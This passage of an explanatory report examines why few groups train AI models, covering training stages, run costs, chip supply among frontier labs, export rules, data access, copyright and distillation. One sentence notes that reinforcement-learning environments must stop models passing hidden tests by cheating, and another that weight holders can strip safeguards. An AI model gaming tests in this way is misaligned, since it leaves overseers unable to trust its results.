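# Concentration and diversity in AI model development: what stops small groups from training models, and what would follow if many did

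## What does it mean to make an AI model, and what would count as a more diverse field?

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers it learned from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Large language models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, learn mainly from text. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, train models at or near the highest capability reached so far, and many other organisations rent or adapt those models. Some economists and philosophers would like many more groups to train their own models, while others expect a crowded field to be harder to keep safe. "Making a model" covers a range of activities that differ enormously in cost and in how much of the finished model is the maker's own work, although both sides tend to speak of it as a single activity.

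### From raw text to a working service

Developers first gather text, much of it from the web, and clean it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes cleaning as removing duplicates and harmful material and putting the rest into a standard form, which can take a lot of human labour. A small separate program, the tokenizer, then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. How it cuts them depends on the languages its builders had in mind. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Indian company Gnani.AI adapted a model from the chipmaker NVIDIA whose tokenizer broke the average Malayalam word into about five tokens. Because a model processes text token by token, Malayalam speakers' text needed more processing, which the team calls a language tax.

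Pretraining is the next stage and usually the largest. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strengths, called weights. The weights, plus some related numbers, are the model's parameters, so a "32B" model has 32 billion of them. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct token slightly more likely. After trillions of predictions, the result is a base model, which continues text fluently but works poorly as an assistant.

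Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give an unusually full account of one such project at the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. Pretraining their 32B model on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 9.5 days on 512 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) and then 35 days on 1,024, restarts after crashes included. Multiply chips by hours and the total is roughly 980,000 GPU-hours. The other common unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A rule of thumb allows six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction, so this run needed about

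6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

FLOP count the arithmetic operations in a training run, regardless of the hardware. GPU-hours also depend on how fast the chips are and how fully the engineers use them. In this case, each chip averaged roughly 300 trillion useful operations a second. Two short stages followed, one on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents.

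Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. The Olmo team first trained the model to imitate worked examples, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and earns a reward for good results. This uses far less data than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the smaller 7B Olmo model saw 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining and 45 billion in post-training. At about four bytes a token, that is nearly 24 terabytes against 180 gigabytes.

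Developers test models throughout this process. Ettinger and colleagues made many early decisions by training small models and comparing their scores. They needed a special set of tests for this, because small models often do no better than chance on the usual ones. Later, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specification. The next stage is serving, which means loading the parameters onto chips and running the model for users. Bengio and colleagues distinguish between a model, such as GPT-5, and a system, such as ChatGPT, which wraps models in an interface, web access and filters. They also note that different developers sometimes carry out different stages, and who counts as "making" a model depends on how those stages are divided.

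A model's total parameter count can overstate the computation it needs, because many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design. In this design, a layer holds several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them (*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals*, 2026). Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, has 47 billion parameters but uses about 13 billion on any one token. It has eight experts per layer and picks two for each token. These figures imply just under 6 billion parameters per expert, plus just under 2 billion that every token uses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the computation per token depends on the active parameters, while the memory needed depends on the total. A small group can therefore run such a model with relatively little computation per token, but its chips must still hold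 the whole model.

### Five ways to make a model

A group that wants its own model doesn't have to do all of this. The options below are listed roughly from least to most expensive, and by far the largest increase in cost comes with the last one.

| Way of making a model | What the maker can change | What the maker inherits |
|---|---|---|
| Small adapter | Tone, format, narrow skills | Every original parameter, unaltered |
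| Full fine-tuning | Any parameter, by means of examples | Architecture, tokenizer, most knowledge |
| Reinforcement learning on an open-weight model | How the model goes about its tasks | Architecture, tokenizer, most knowledge |
| Continued pretraining | Knowledge, languages, sometimes the vocabulary | Architecture, starting parameters, traces of the original data |
| Pretraining from scratch | Everything | No parameters, though often shared data and methods |

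The most common adapter comes from *LoRA* (2021). The method freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is a correction to it:

W′ = W + γBA,

where γ is a fixed scaling number. Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds almost 17 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter holds about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. One copy of the base model can serve many such adapters at once. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide from an American AI company, an adapter has room for the datasets typical of post-training but not for those on the scale of pretraining. It is a poor vehicle for a large body of new knowledge.

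Full fine-tuning can change every parameter in a model, so the computers must store several extra numbers for each parameter during training. Thinking Machines estimates that full fine-tuning takes about ten times as many chips as running the model.

In reinforcement learning, the maker supplies tasks and a way to score attempts, and the model makes many attempts at each task. (Reinforcement learning can train an adapter or all of the model's parameters, so the order in the table is only approximate.) Researchers disagree about how much this adds. Some hold that it mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from Cursor, the company behind a popular code editor, acknowledges that view but reports that the model also solved a wider range of problems. Gaps in the rewards can also affect how a model behaves. Gnani's model drifted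 into answering Indian-language questions in English because no reward depended on the language of the answer.

Continued pretraining changes an existing model more deeply. Gnani added 32,000 tokens for Indian scripts to NVIDIA's vocabulary of 131,072. Each new token started as the average of the older tokens that used to spell it, so the model did not have to learn it from scratch. The team then trained the model on large amounts of English and Indian-language text before post-training. They kept all 52 layers of NVIDIA's design, so the model that the title calls "sovereign" has an American architecture.

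Cursor did something similar with Composer 2. It started from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor continued pretraining on a mix of data that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on all parameters. The company didn't mention Kimi at launch. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the origin came out after Kimi employees examined the model, and a Cursor co-founder called the omission "a miss". A Cursor employee said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the pretraining. If so, Cursor did most of the training itself, but it started from parameters that another company had already trained.

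Only pretraining from scratch gives the maker a free choice of architecture, tokenizer and data. Even models pretrained separately can have a common source, since two groups may start from the same scrape of the web. A group may also use distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. This can pass on the stronger model's habits and mistakes without copying any of its parameters.

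### What open weights allow

Every option except the last starts from someone else's model. Outsiders can only send requests to a closed model over the internet and perhaps fine-tune it on the owner's servers, within limits the owner sets. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from full open source, which also requires the training code and data and a licence that leaves people free to use and modify them, though the exact requirements are still disputed. Olmo 3 is fully open. Its makers published the data and the intermediate versions as well as the final one, so another group could start from an intermediate version and train it differently. Groups that download only the finished parameters have to accept the developer's earlier decisions, often without knowing what they were.

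A release is also permanent. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a flaw in the original may remain in every model that others built from it.

### Three things people mean by diversity

When people call for a more diverse field, they may mean many producers, many lineages, or models that behave differently.

Producers, the organisations that release models, are the simplest to count. A lineage is the chain of base models and training data from which a model descends. The number of producers can differ widely from the number of lineages. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) had to recognise this difference in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, which studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. If one company adapts another company's base model and someone downloads the result, either company could reasonably get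 credit for the download. Crediting the company that adapted the model measures producers, while crediting the company that made the base model comes closer to measuring lineages.

Model lineages are hard to trace. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, note that Hugging Face lets makers name a parent model but doesn't require or check this, and most models there have no parent listed. Their tool compares samples of models' parameters for signs of shared ancestry. Some models have several parents because their makers blended the weights of existing models.

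The third meaning of diversity is difference in how models behave. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) defines it as the extent to which models with different data, architectures or objectives give divergent outputs for the same input. Users who want one model to catch another's mistakes need models that make different mistakes, and different wording helps little with this. Suppose two models each get 10 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1 per cent of questions, but if they fail on the same questions, the second model will catch none of the first's mistakes. Errors that coincide more often than they would by chance are called correlated errors.

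In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue that the deepest differences between AI systems come from varying their data and architecture. They also see value in varying a single model's answers, either through random sampling or by prompting it to reason as, say, an economist or a political theorist. But a model that criticises its own answer usually still has the gap that caused the error. Singer and Garzino Demo don't count a mixture-of-experts model as "many", because its experts train together towards one goal and share the same blind spots.

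An invented case shows how far the three can differ. Imagine a country with three companies, each of which has pretrained a model from scratch. One of them, Alder, releases its weights. Within a year, 27 organisations, including a hospital group and a newspaper, have added adapters to Alder's model and put their own names on the results. The country now has thirty producers but still only three lineages. Suppose Alder's training data contained almost nothing about a dangerous interaction between two common drugs, and people who ask its model get the answer that the combination is safe. None of the 27 thought to train on that point, so all their models repeat the error, the hospital group's in clinical prose and the newspaper's in a chattier style. A patient who consults five of them gets the same wrong answer from each. This is algorithmic monoculture, in which many people rely on the same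 model or on models that fail alike, and a list of producers would not reveal it.

The case assumes that light adaptation doesn't change the underlying errors, which would need to be tested on real models. Models developed separately might also become similar through shared data or distillation, and heavy retraining might make two models built from the same base very different.

Even a good count measures only part of diversity. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (2025) describes a framework by the researcher Andy Stirling that has three components: variety (the number of categories), balance (how evenly the members are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). Ten bird species have the same variety as five bird and five insect species, but less disparity. A field with twenty lineages would have plenty of variety but very little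 balance if nearly everyone used one of them.

### The opposed hopes and fears

Some people favour spreading AI development across more groups because they fear that a few firms will control who can compete. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that firms controlling chips, cloud services and data could favour their own products and shut out rivals, and that countries without AI industries of their own could be exposed to a foreign supplier's prices or to export controls. It calls for a market that newcomers can realistically enter, and credits open models with lowering the cost of entry. Singer and Garzino Demo hope that diversity will improve scientific discovery. They recall that most researchers once blamed stomach ulcers on acid, while a few dissenters kept defending the bacterial explanation that turned out to be right. They argue that a community of unlike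 models would similarly be slow to settle on a wrong answer. More producers may be enough to keep prices in check, even if they all build on a handful of base models, but the scientific benefit depends on models that actually differ.

Those who favour concentration fear losing control of capable models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and fix a fault for every user at once. Nobody can do that for copies on thousands of private machines, and Bengio and colleagues note that people who hold the weights can remove safeguards far more easily. With more developers, there is also more chance that one may neglect safety, particularly if they are racing each other. Supporters of concentration hope that a few well-funded developers, under close supervision, could afford serious safety work, and that governments would have fewer firms to inspect. The worry applies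 even when developers share a lineage. In the invented country, regulators would have thirty makers to watch, although 28 of them share one base model.

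## What does it cost to train a model, and who has the chips?

Pretraining a model from scratch costs far more than any other way of making one. Outsiders can estimate the computing cost fairly well, because the amount of arithmetic depends mostly on the size of the model and how much text it learns from, and cloud companies rent out chips by the hour. It is harder to estimate how much a developer spent deciding what to train, which is usually more than the cost of the final training run.

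### The price of a single run

The first step is to count operations with the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for the prediction. The correction takes twice as much arithmetic because the computer has to calculate how the error depends on each parameter and also on the signals that each layer sent to the next. So:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens.

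The second step turns operations into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves, which is well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. There are 3,600 seconds in an hour, so the expression in brackets is the number of useful operations one chip completes in an hour. Denain and Wu (2026) use this formula in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a study for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the industry. They take a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, the figure for the H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip from 2022, and for the closely related H800.

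At 25 per cent utilisation, such a chip completes about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour. The table gives the cost of four sizes of run at $2 per chip-hour.

| Run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost | Chips needed to finish in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10²² | 29,000 | $58,000 | 14 |
| 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | 534,000 | $1.1 million | 250 |
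| 23 billion active parameters, 18 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million | $5.6 million | 1,300 |
| A frontier-scale run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 562 million | $1.1 billion | 260,000 |

A university department could pay for the first of these runs out of a modest grant, but the last costs more than 19,000 times as much. The third run costs five times as much as the second, even though its model has fewer active parameters, because that model is trained on sixteen times as much text.

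The formula gives about 1.2 million GPU-hours for the 32B Olmo 3 run, which took about 980,000 because the engineers got more than the assumed 25 per cent of peak speed out of their chips. Utilisation varies a good deal between teams, as does the rent they pay, so Denain and Wu use ranges of roughly 15 to 35 per cent and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Across those ranges, the 72-billion-parameter run costs between about $570,000 and $2.7 million. Storing numbers less precisely can also save money, because it lets the chip work faster. For one model trained this way, Denain and Wu use a peak speed about 50 per cent higher, which cuts the cost by a third if utilisation stays the same.

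The formula covers only the arithmetic of one successful run, so a budget must also include staff, data, storage, testing and an allowance for crashes. Long documents add some arithmetic that the rule of six leaves out, because the model compares tokens with one another. Reinforcement learning is harder to price. The model spends most of that stage writing out attempts at its tasks, which uses chips much less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu put utilisation at 5 to 20 per cent in their main text but at 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. An operation at 5 per cent utilisation costs five times as much as the same operation at 25 per cent, so the price of a model that relies heavily on reinforcement learning is much less certain than it appears in the table.

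The formula also treats all GPU-hours as interchangeable. One chip would take about 61 years to finish the second run in the table. A group that wants its model this year needs some 250 chips at the same time, normally in one building and with fast links between them. (Some researchers are trying to pool chips that are far apart.)

### Exploration costs more than the final run

Developers go through a lot of trial and error before the final training run. They train small models to compare methods, pay for computing to generate artificial training data, and sometimes train large models they never release. Companies rarely publish what this costs, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

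Denain and Wu compared those figures with the estimated cost of the final training runs for each company's released models. They took the FLOP for each model from Epoch's database, or estimated a range where the developer had disclosed too little, and converted it to dollars with the formula above. To see how much their assumptions mattered, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation and price. They matched each year of spending to models released about three months later, because the research comes before the release. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch estimate.

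OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million, or 9.6 per cent, went to final training runs. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, which spent $141 million, and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, which spent $216 million.

These shares are rough, especially for MiniMax. Much of its training bill came from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That figure is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu removed the cost of Hailuo's final runs but not the cost of the research that led to them. Z.ai's figure covers the computing it bought from other firms but leaves out research on its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 per cent. Experiments leave chips idle more often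 than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computing operations than of spending. But none of these corrections looks large enough to make the final run the main expense at any of the three companies.

If a newcomer had to explore at the same rate, its total research compute budget, including the final run, would be roughly four to ten times the cost of the final run. The $1.1 million run in the table would then require a budget of about $5 million to $11 million, and the frontier-scale run would require $5 billion to $12 billion.

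A leading developer has to test many ideas that turn out not to work. Followers may be able to skip much of this testing by reading the published papers, hearing rumours about the rest, studying how the leader's model behaves, or training on its outputs. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Denain and Wu reason that if followers do save money this way, they should put a larger share of their budget into final runs than the leaders do.

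MiniMax seems to fit. Its share is more than twice OpenAI's, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. It may also have learned from Claude, because Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, although the model could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web. MiniMax's apparent lead also depends largely on the cost of Hailuo, which is uncertain. Denain and Wu conclude that the evidence is weak in either direction, because it covers three companies and the ranges are so wide.

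The share of spending may also be the wrong thing to measure. Z.ai spent about $190 million on everything other than final runs, while OpenAI spent some $4.5 billion. A follower can save a lot by cutting its exploration and its final runs by the same proportion, yet its share won't change. A better test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same level of capability, but these accounts don't allow that comparison.

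Copying is cheapest for a group that wants the same kind of model as the leader. A group that wants to try an unusual architecture, or train on very different data, can borrow fewer results and must pay for more of its own experiments. The savings from copying are therefore likely to increase the number of producers more than the variety of their models.

### What frontier developers now spend

Training compute for AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI, mostly because developers spent more and partly because hardware improved. At that rate, matching the leaders in two years would take about 19 times as much compute as matching them today.

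Anthropic's accounts are unusually direct evidence of the cost. The company filed the prospectus for its planned public share sale, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. The filing lists compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An amended version a week later added the third quarter, for which the research firm Sacra gives a figure of $9.863 billion, more than for the previous six months combined. Compute expense equalled 58 per cent of the quarter's revenue, according to Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026).

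Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023. Epoch's Josh You calculates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that its spending has roughly quadrupled each year since then, while OpenAI's has tripled.

These sums also pay for the chips used to answer customers' requests, and a company needs more of those as its sales grow. Companies seldom publish the split between training and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and training and about half for serving users. Anthropic has proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that developers report how they allocate their compute, which would replace some of this guesswork.

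Staff are the other large expense. In a breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion. Research compute took 42 per cent and serving customers 28 per cent, which left $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Those numbers rest on press reports of the company's own projections, so they are less solid than the prospectus. The figures for the two Chinese companies come from their listing documents. At MiniMax, staff accounted for 15 per cent of expenses and research compute for 45 per cent in the first nine months of 2025. At Z.ai, the shares were 23 and 59 per cent in the first half of the year. Compute cost more than staff at all three companies, but Z.ai still spent $72 million on staff in six months, more than ten times the price of the third run in the table.

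### Rents went up in 2026

The price of renting an H100 rose in 2026, even though the chip went on sale in 2022 and NVIDIA has released several faster ones since. Computer hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages, so a small group might have hoped to rent H100s for less.

By May, the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30 per cent in the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) reports that the H100 rental rate on Ornn, a trading platform for AI computing, rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips had apparently turned to older ones. The rate fluctuated during that month between roughly $2.50 and more than $3.

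Part of the spread in rental prices comes from how people measure them. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At those prices, the 72-billion-parameter run costs about $1.5 million or $1.9 million instead of $1.1 million. Customers with long leases have faced increases too. On a call with investors on 17 November, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, described customers renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026).

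For the smallest run in the table, the October prices add between $20,000 and $45,000, which a determined group can probably find. The increase matters more to a group whose budget was already stretched, and volatile prices make it hard to write a grant application for a run that will start in a year. Epoch AI thinks the shortage was most likely caused by OpenAI and Anthropic buying so much computing. If that's right, the growth of these two companies has raised the price of computing for everyone else.

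### Who uses the world's AI chips

The leading developers don't yet use most of the supply of chips. Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. In September 2026 it published these estimates for the five frontier developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median estimate) | 90 per cent interval |
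|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because both companies own huge numbers of chips and also use them for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. OpenAI's figure is more certain because the company has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw.

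OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s. If it used them for nothing else, it could finish the frontier-scale run from the first table in about two weeks, while a group with 64 H100s would need about a thousand years.

Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but not all were running yet. If data centres took three months to install new chips, about 16 million were running. The five medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38 per cent of the running chips, which fits Epoch's judgement in May that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. But if installation took six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five had around 51 per cent. Epoch describes these estimates as more tentative than its usual work.

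The remaining chips are already in use by smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models for customers, and groups working on recommendation systems, image and video generation, biology and robotics. A new group that wants chips has to outbid one of these users or wait for new supply.

The share outside the top laboratories could also shrink quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, and it offers a simple illustration. Suppose the two start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. After *t* years their share is

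20% × (4/3)ᵗ,

which reaches about 40 per cent after two and a half years and more than 80 per cent after five. The answer is sensitive to the gap between the two growth rates. If the pair grew only 20 per cent faster than the world each year, instead of 33 per cent, their share would take almost four years to double. On the other hand, the world total may grow more slowly than Epoch assumed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world total grew at that rate and the two leaders still quadrupled theirs, their share would double in about eighteen months.

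Everyone else can have more chips even as their share falls. In Epoch's illustration, the world's stock grows so fast that the amount left for others reaches about fifty times today's level shortly before the fifth year. That amount then collapses, and by the middle of the sixth year the two leading companies would need every chip on Earth. The trend has to break before then. Either the leaders slow down or the industry builds much faster, and Epoch doubts that it can build fast enough without an economic transformation. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and it would have to more than double every year for the leaders to keep growing fourfold.

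The total supply of chips is unlikely to be the main limit on small groups in the next few years. The number of chips outside the top laboratories should grow, but competitive training runs will also get larger, and other customers may already have contracts for the new capacity.

### Reserved capacity and export rules

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use, mostly under contracts that run for years. Anthropic's amended prospectus listed about $895.4 billion in commitments, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $448 billion of that is due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Anthropic’s spending exposes AI’s profit problem*). Seven contracts in the October version of the prospectus totalled $630 billion. Anthropic cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value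 (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*), so it must pay for that capacity even if it doesn't need it.

In return, the company gets a lower price. In the third quarter Anthropic needed more computing than it had reserved and bought $5.0 billion of it at short notice, equal to about half of its compute bill. The prospectus states that this cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. Small groups are in that position all the time. A university laboratory or a young company can't credibly promise to pay rent for a decade, so it buys for a few weeks or months at whatever the market charges. (Whether a developer can earn back commitments on Anthropic's scale is a separate problem.)

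Building a data centre is hardly an alternative for a small group. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that one drawing a gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. A gigawatt is about half of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

Long contracts can help outsiders in some ways. A cloud company that has a customer signed up for years can more easily raise the money to build, and some of the chips in those buildings may later reach the open market. Reserved capacity can also change hands. In 2026 xAI, which Epoch's table lists as SpaceXAI, rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, another frontier developer. That deal and part of a second site may cost Anthropic up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Smaller amounts are easier to find. The advertised prices from October came from 34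 providers, so a group that needs a few dozen chips, or even the 250 for the second run in the table, can shop around, but thousands of linked chips for several months are harder to find.

Some developers also face legal limits on the chips they can buy. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and NVIDIA made the H800 for Chinese buyers under an earlier version of the rules. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links between chips, so the chips spend more of each hour waiting. Denain and Wu therefore assume lower utilisation in the cost formula than Epoch normally does, and the same model costs more to train.

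Chinese developers could avoid the export limits by renting chips in data centres abroad, since the chips did not have to enter China. A US rule targeting this route took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

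The effects may reach groups outside China. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Companies that build on Moonshot's models, as Cursor did with Composer 2, would then have to use older ones for longer or switch to another base model.

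## What data do small groups lack?

A small group can download enough free text to pretrain a respectable model. Data for post-training is harder to get. It includes records of people working with a model, corrections from specialists, and practice tasks with reliable scoring, and the companies that have it mostly keep it private. The usual workaround is distillation, which became the subject of a diplomatic dispute between the United States and China in 2026.

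### Text for pretraining

Most open collections start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages. FineWeb, which Hugging Face released in 2024, holds about 15 trillion tokens of cleaned web text, nearly three times what Olmo 3 used for pretraining. DCLM, from a group of universities and companies, offers a raw pool of 240 trillion tokens for researchers to test their own filtering methods. FineWeb takes up about 44 terabytes, and Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that volunteers with ordinary hardware struggle even to download and store collections this large. Disks still cost little compared with the chips for a training run.

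The owners of most of these pages never agreed to this use. The Common Pile, which the research group EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, avoids the problem by including only openly licensed and public-domain text. It holds about eight terabytes, or roughly 2 trillion tokens at four bytes each, and cleaning removes much of that. Its makers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on it, which did about as well as Meta's Llama models of that size from 2023. A group that wants to avoid copyright disputes can therefore train a decent small model, but it doesn't have enough text to repeat the Olmo 3 run without using the same documents several times.

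More websites are restricting crawlers. A site can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which they can ignore, or it can block them outright. *Consent in Crisis* (2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. Within a year, sites had used robots.txt to restrict about 5 per cent of the tokens in C4, a widely used training set, and at least 28 per cent of the tokens from its most important and best-maintained sources. Sites' terms of service restricted 45 per cent of C4. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers.

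Newcomers can still use the older copies to train on the web as it was a few years ago, but they have more trouble getting recent text, particularly from news sites and forums. Large companies can pay for it. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its users' posts, more than fifty times the computing cost of the 72-billion-parameter run priced earlier.

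### Who can afford the legal risk?

A developer can also use protected text without permission and risk a lawsuit. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that the company had no right to build a library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. The settlement was more than ten times what MiniMax spent on research compute in a year, yet Anthropic kept growing. At the same rate, a university laboratory that had used 10,000 pirated books would owe $30 million.

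The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and much of the law is still unsettled. This uncertainty is harder on small groups, which have fewer lawyers and might not survive losing a single case. It is hardest on groups that want to be open. Tan and colleagues note that unclear copyright and differences between countries' laws make developers reluctant to share data. A project that publishes its training data lets other groups check and reuse its work, but it also gives copyright holders a searchable list of what it copied. A company that keeps its data secret is harder to sue, so current law gives developers a reason not to publish.

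### Feedback from users and specialists

Small groups lack records of how people use AI services, which only the companies running those services can see, whereas anyone can read a public web page. For example, a programmer may ask a coding assistant for a change, reject the first attempt, paste in an error message from the second and accept the third. The company now has a realistic task, two failed attempts, an explanation of what was wrong and a solution that a competent person approved. It can train a model to imitate the accepted version or to prefer it over the rejected ones, or turn the task into an exercise for reinforcement learning. If the model improves, more programmers use it and the company collects more records.

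Tan and colleagues call this a compounding advantage for closed developers. They add that prices push programmers towards the companies' own tools. A subscription to a leading coding assistant usually requires the company's own software, which records the whole process. Programmers can use the same models through independent software, but they must then pay for each request, which costs several times as much. Even people who build open-source projects therefore supply training material to closed developers.

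Hundreds of organisations may run copies of the same open-weight model, each with its own users, and the original developer usually has no agreement to see any of their records. A small company with a popular product is better placed because it can collect data from its own users. Cursor, for example, started from a Chinese base model but can see how programmers work in its own code editor.

The size of this advantage is less clear. Raw logs are messy, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a developer needs a dedicated team to use them. A million conversations about holiday plans may be little more useful than ten thousand. The advantage is probably largest for long tasks such as programming, where people leave detailed evidence of what went wrong.

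Specialist feedback is easier to buy but expensive. If doctors charge $100 an hour and spend half an hour on each answer, correcting 10,000 medical answers costs $500,000, nearly half the computing cost of the 72-billion-parameter run. A group that then wants feedback on legal answers has to pay again.

Reinforcement learning also needs environments, which are software where a model can practise. An environment for programming might contain a copy of a real project, a description of a fault, tools to edit and run the code, and hidden tests that check whether the repair worked. Someone has to build all of this and make sure the model can't pass the tests by cheating. Companies keep the environments they build on their own computers, and outsiders see only the models trained in them. Outsiders can't download an environment as they would a web page, so to copy one they have to guess what it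 contained and build it again.

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes calls for an open ecosystem in which people pool and annotate feedback on AI systems. Tan and colleagues want governments to fund post-training and data as well as pretraining, and to pay for running open models so that the public can use them. Such a public service could collect its own feedback, but it would have to attract users away from better-funded products and get their consent.

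### How distillation works

Rivals want a model's answers because they reflect the feedback its developer paid for. A customer of a closed model can distil it by training another model on its answers.

1. The group chooses a skill, such as fixing faults in code, and writes thousands of prompts that call for it.
2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the replies.
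3. It discards poor replies, for instance by running the code to see whether it works.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's replies word by word.

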